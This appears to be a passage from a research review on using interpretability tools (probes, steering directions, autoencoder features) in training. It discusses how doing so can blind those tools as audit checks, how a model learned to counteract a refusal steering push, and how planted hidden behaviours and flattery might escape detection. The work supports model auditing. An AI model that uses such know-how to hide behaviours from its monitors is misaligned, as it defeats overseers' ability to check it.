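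In models with seven to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests, while inoculation prompts did not consistently help. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emojis as well, because the three tend to occur together. Penalties based on autoencoder features had fewer side effects but were also weaker. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the flattery about physics, only inventing web links fell by a statistically significant amount. Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to concepts that are correlated in the data. Under Shai and colleagues' theory, such concepts would not be expected to separate cleanly either.

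### Whether using a tool in training weakens it as a check

An inspection tool may be less informative for checking a model if the developer also used it to shape the model's training. Suppose 1,000 examples in a dataset reward flattery and a probe detects 900 of them. Removing those leaves 100 that the probe cannot recognize. If the model learns flattery from these, the same probe may well miss it in the model too. A low reading from the probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model has not learned flattery than it would have been without the filtering.

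Bhalla and colleagues found direct evidence that a tool can become less effective during training. They pushed a model's activations along a direction associated with refusal while training it on the preferred answers. Afterwards, the same push had less effect on how often the model refused. Recalculating the direction from the trained model only partly restored the effect, so a shift in the direction could not fully explain the loss. They suggest that the model learned to counteract the push because the data trained it to comply.

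They limited this damage by applying the push to the rejected answers instead. The push then accounted for the refusals there, which reduced the pressure in training to suppress them, and the direction kept much more of its effect. Filtering the data or changing the reward had a similar result. Minder and colleagues also found that deleting a concept's direction during fine-tuning did little to remove the traces that their method detects. They were trying to remove the traces, so this result shows only that one intervention failed to hide them.

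Neither result settles whether training data can make a model easier to audit. Bhalla and colleagues measured how well a direction controls refusals, not whether it would reveal a hidden behaviour. A better test would use one tool to choose the training data, then compare how well that tool and one kept out of training find a planted behaviour. The second tool would have to rely on different measurements of the model. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, steering and both lenses used the same activation differences, so training that hid a behaviour from one could hide it from all three.
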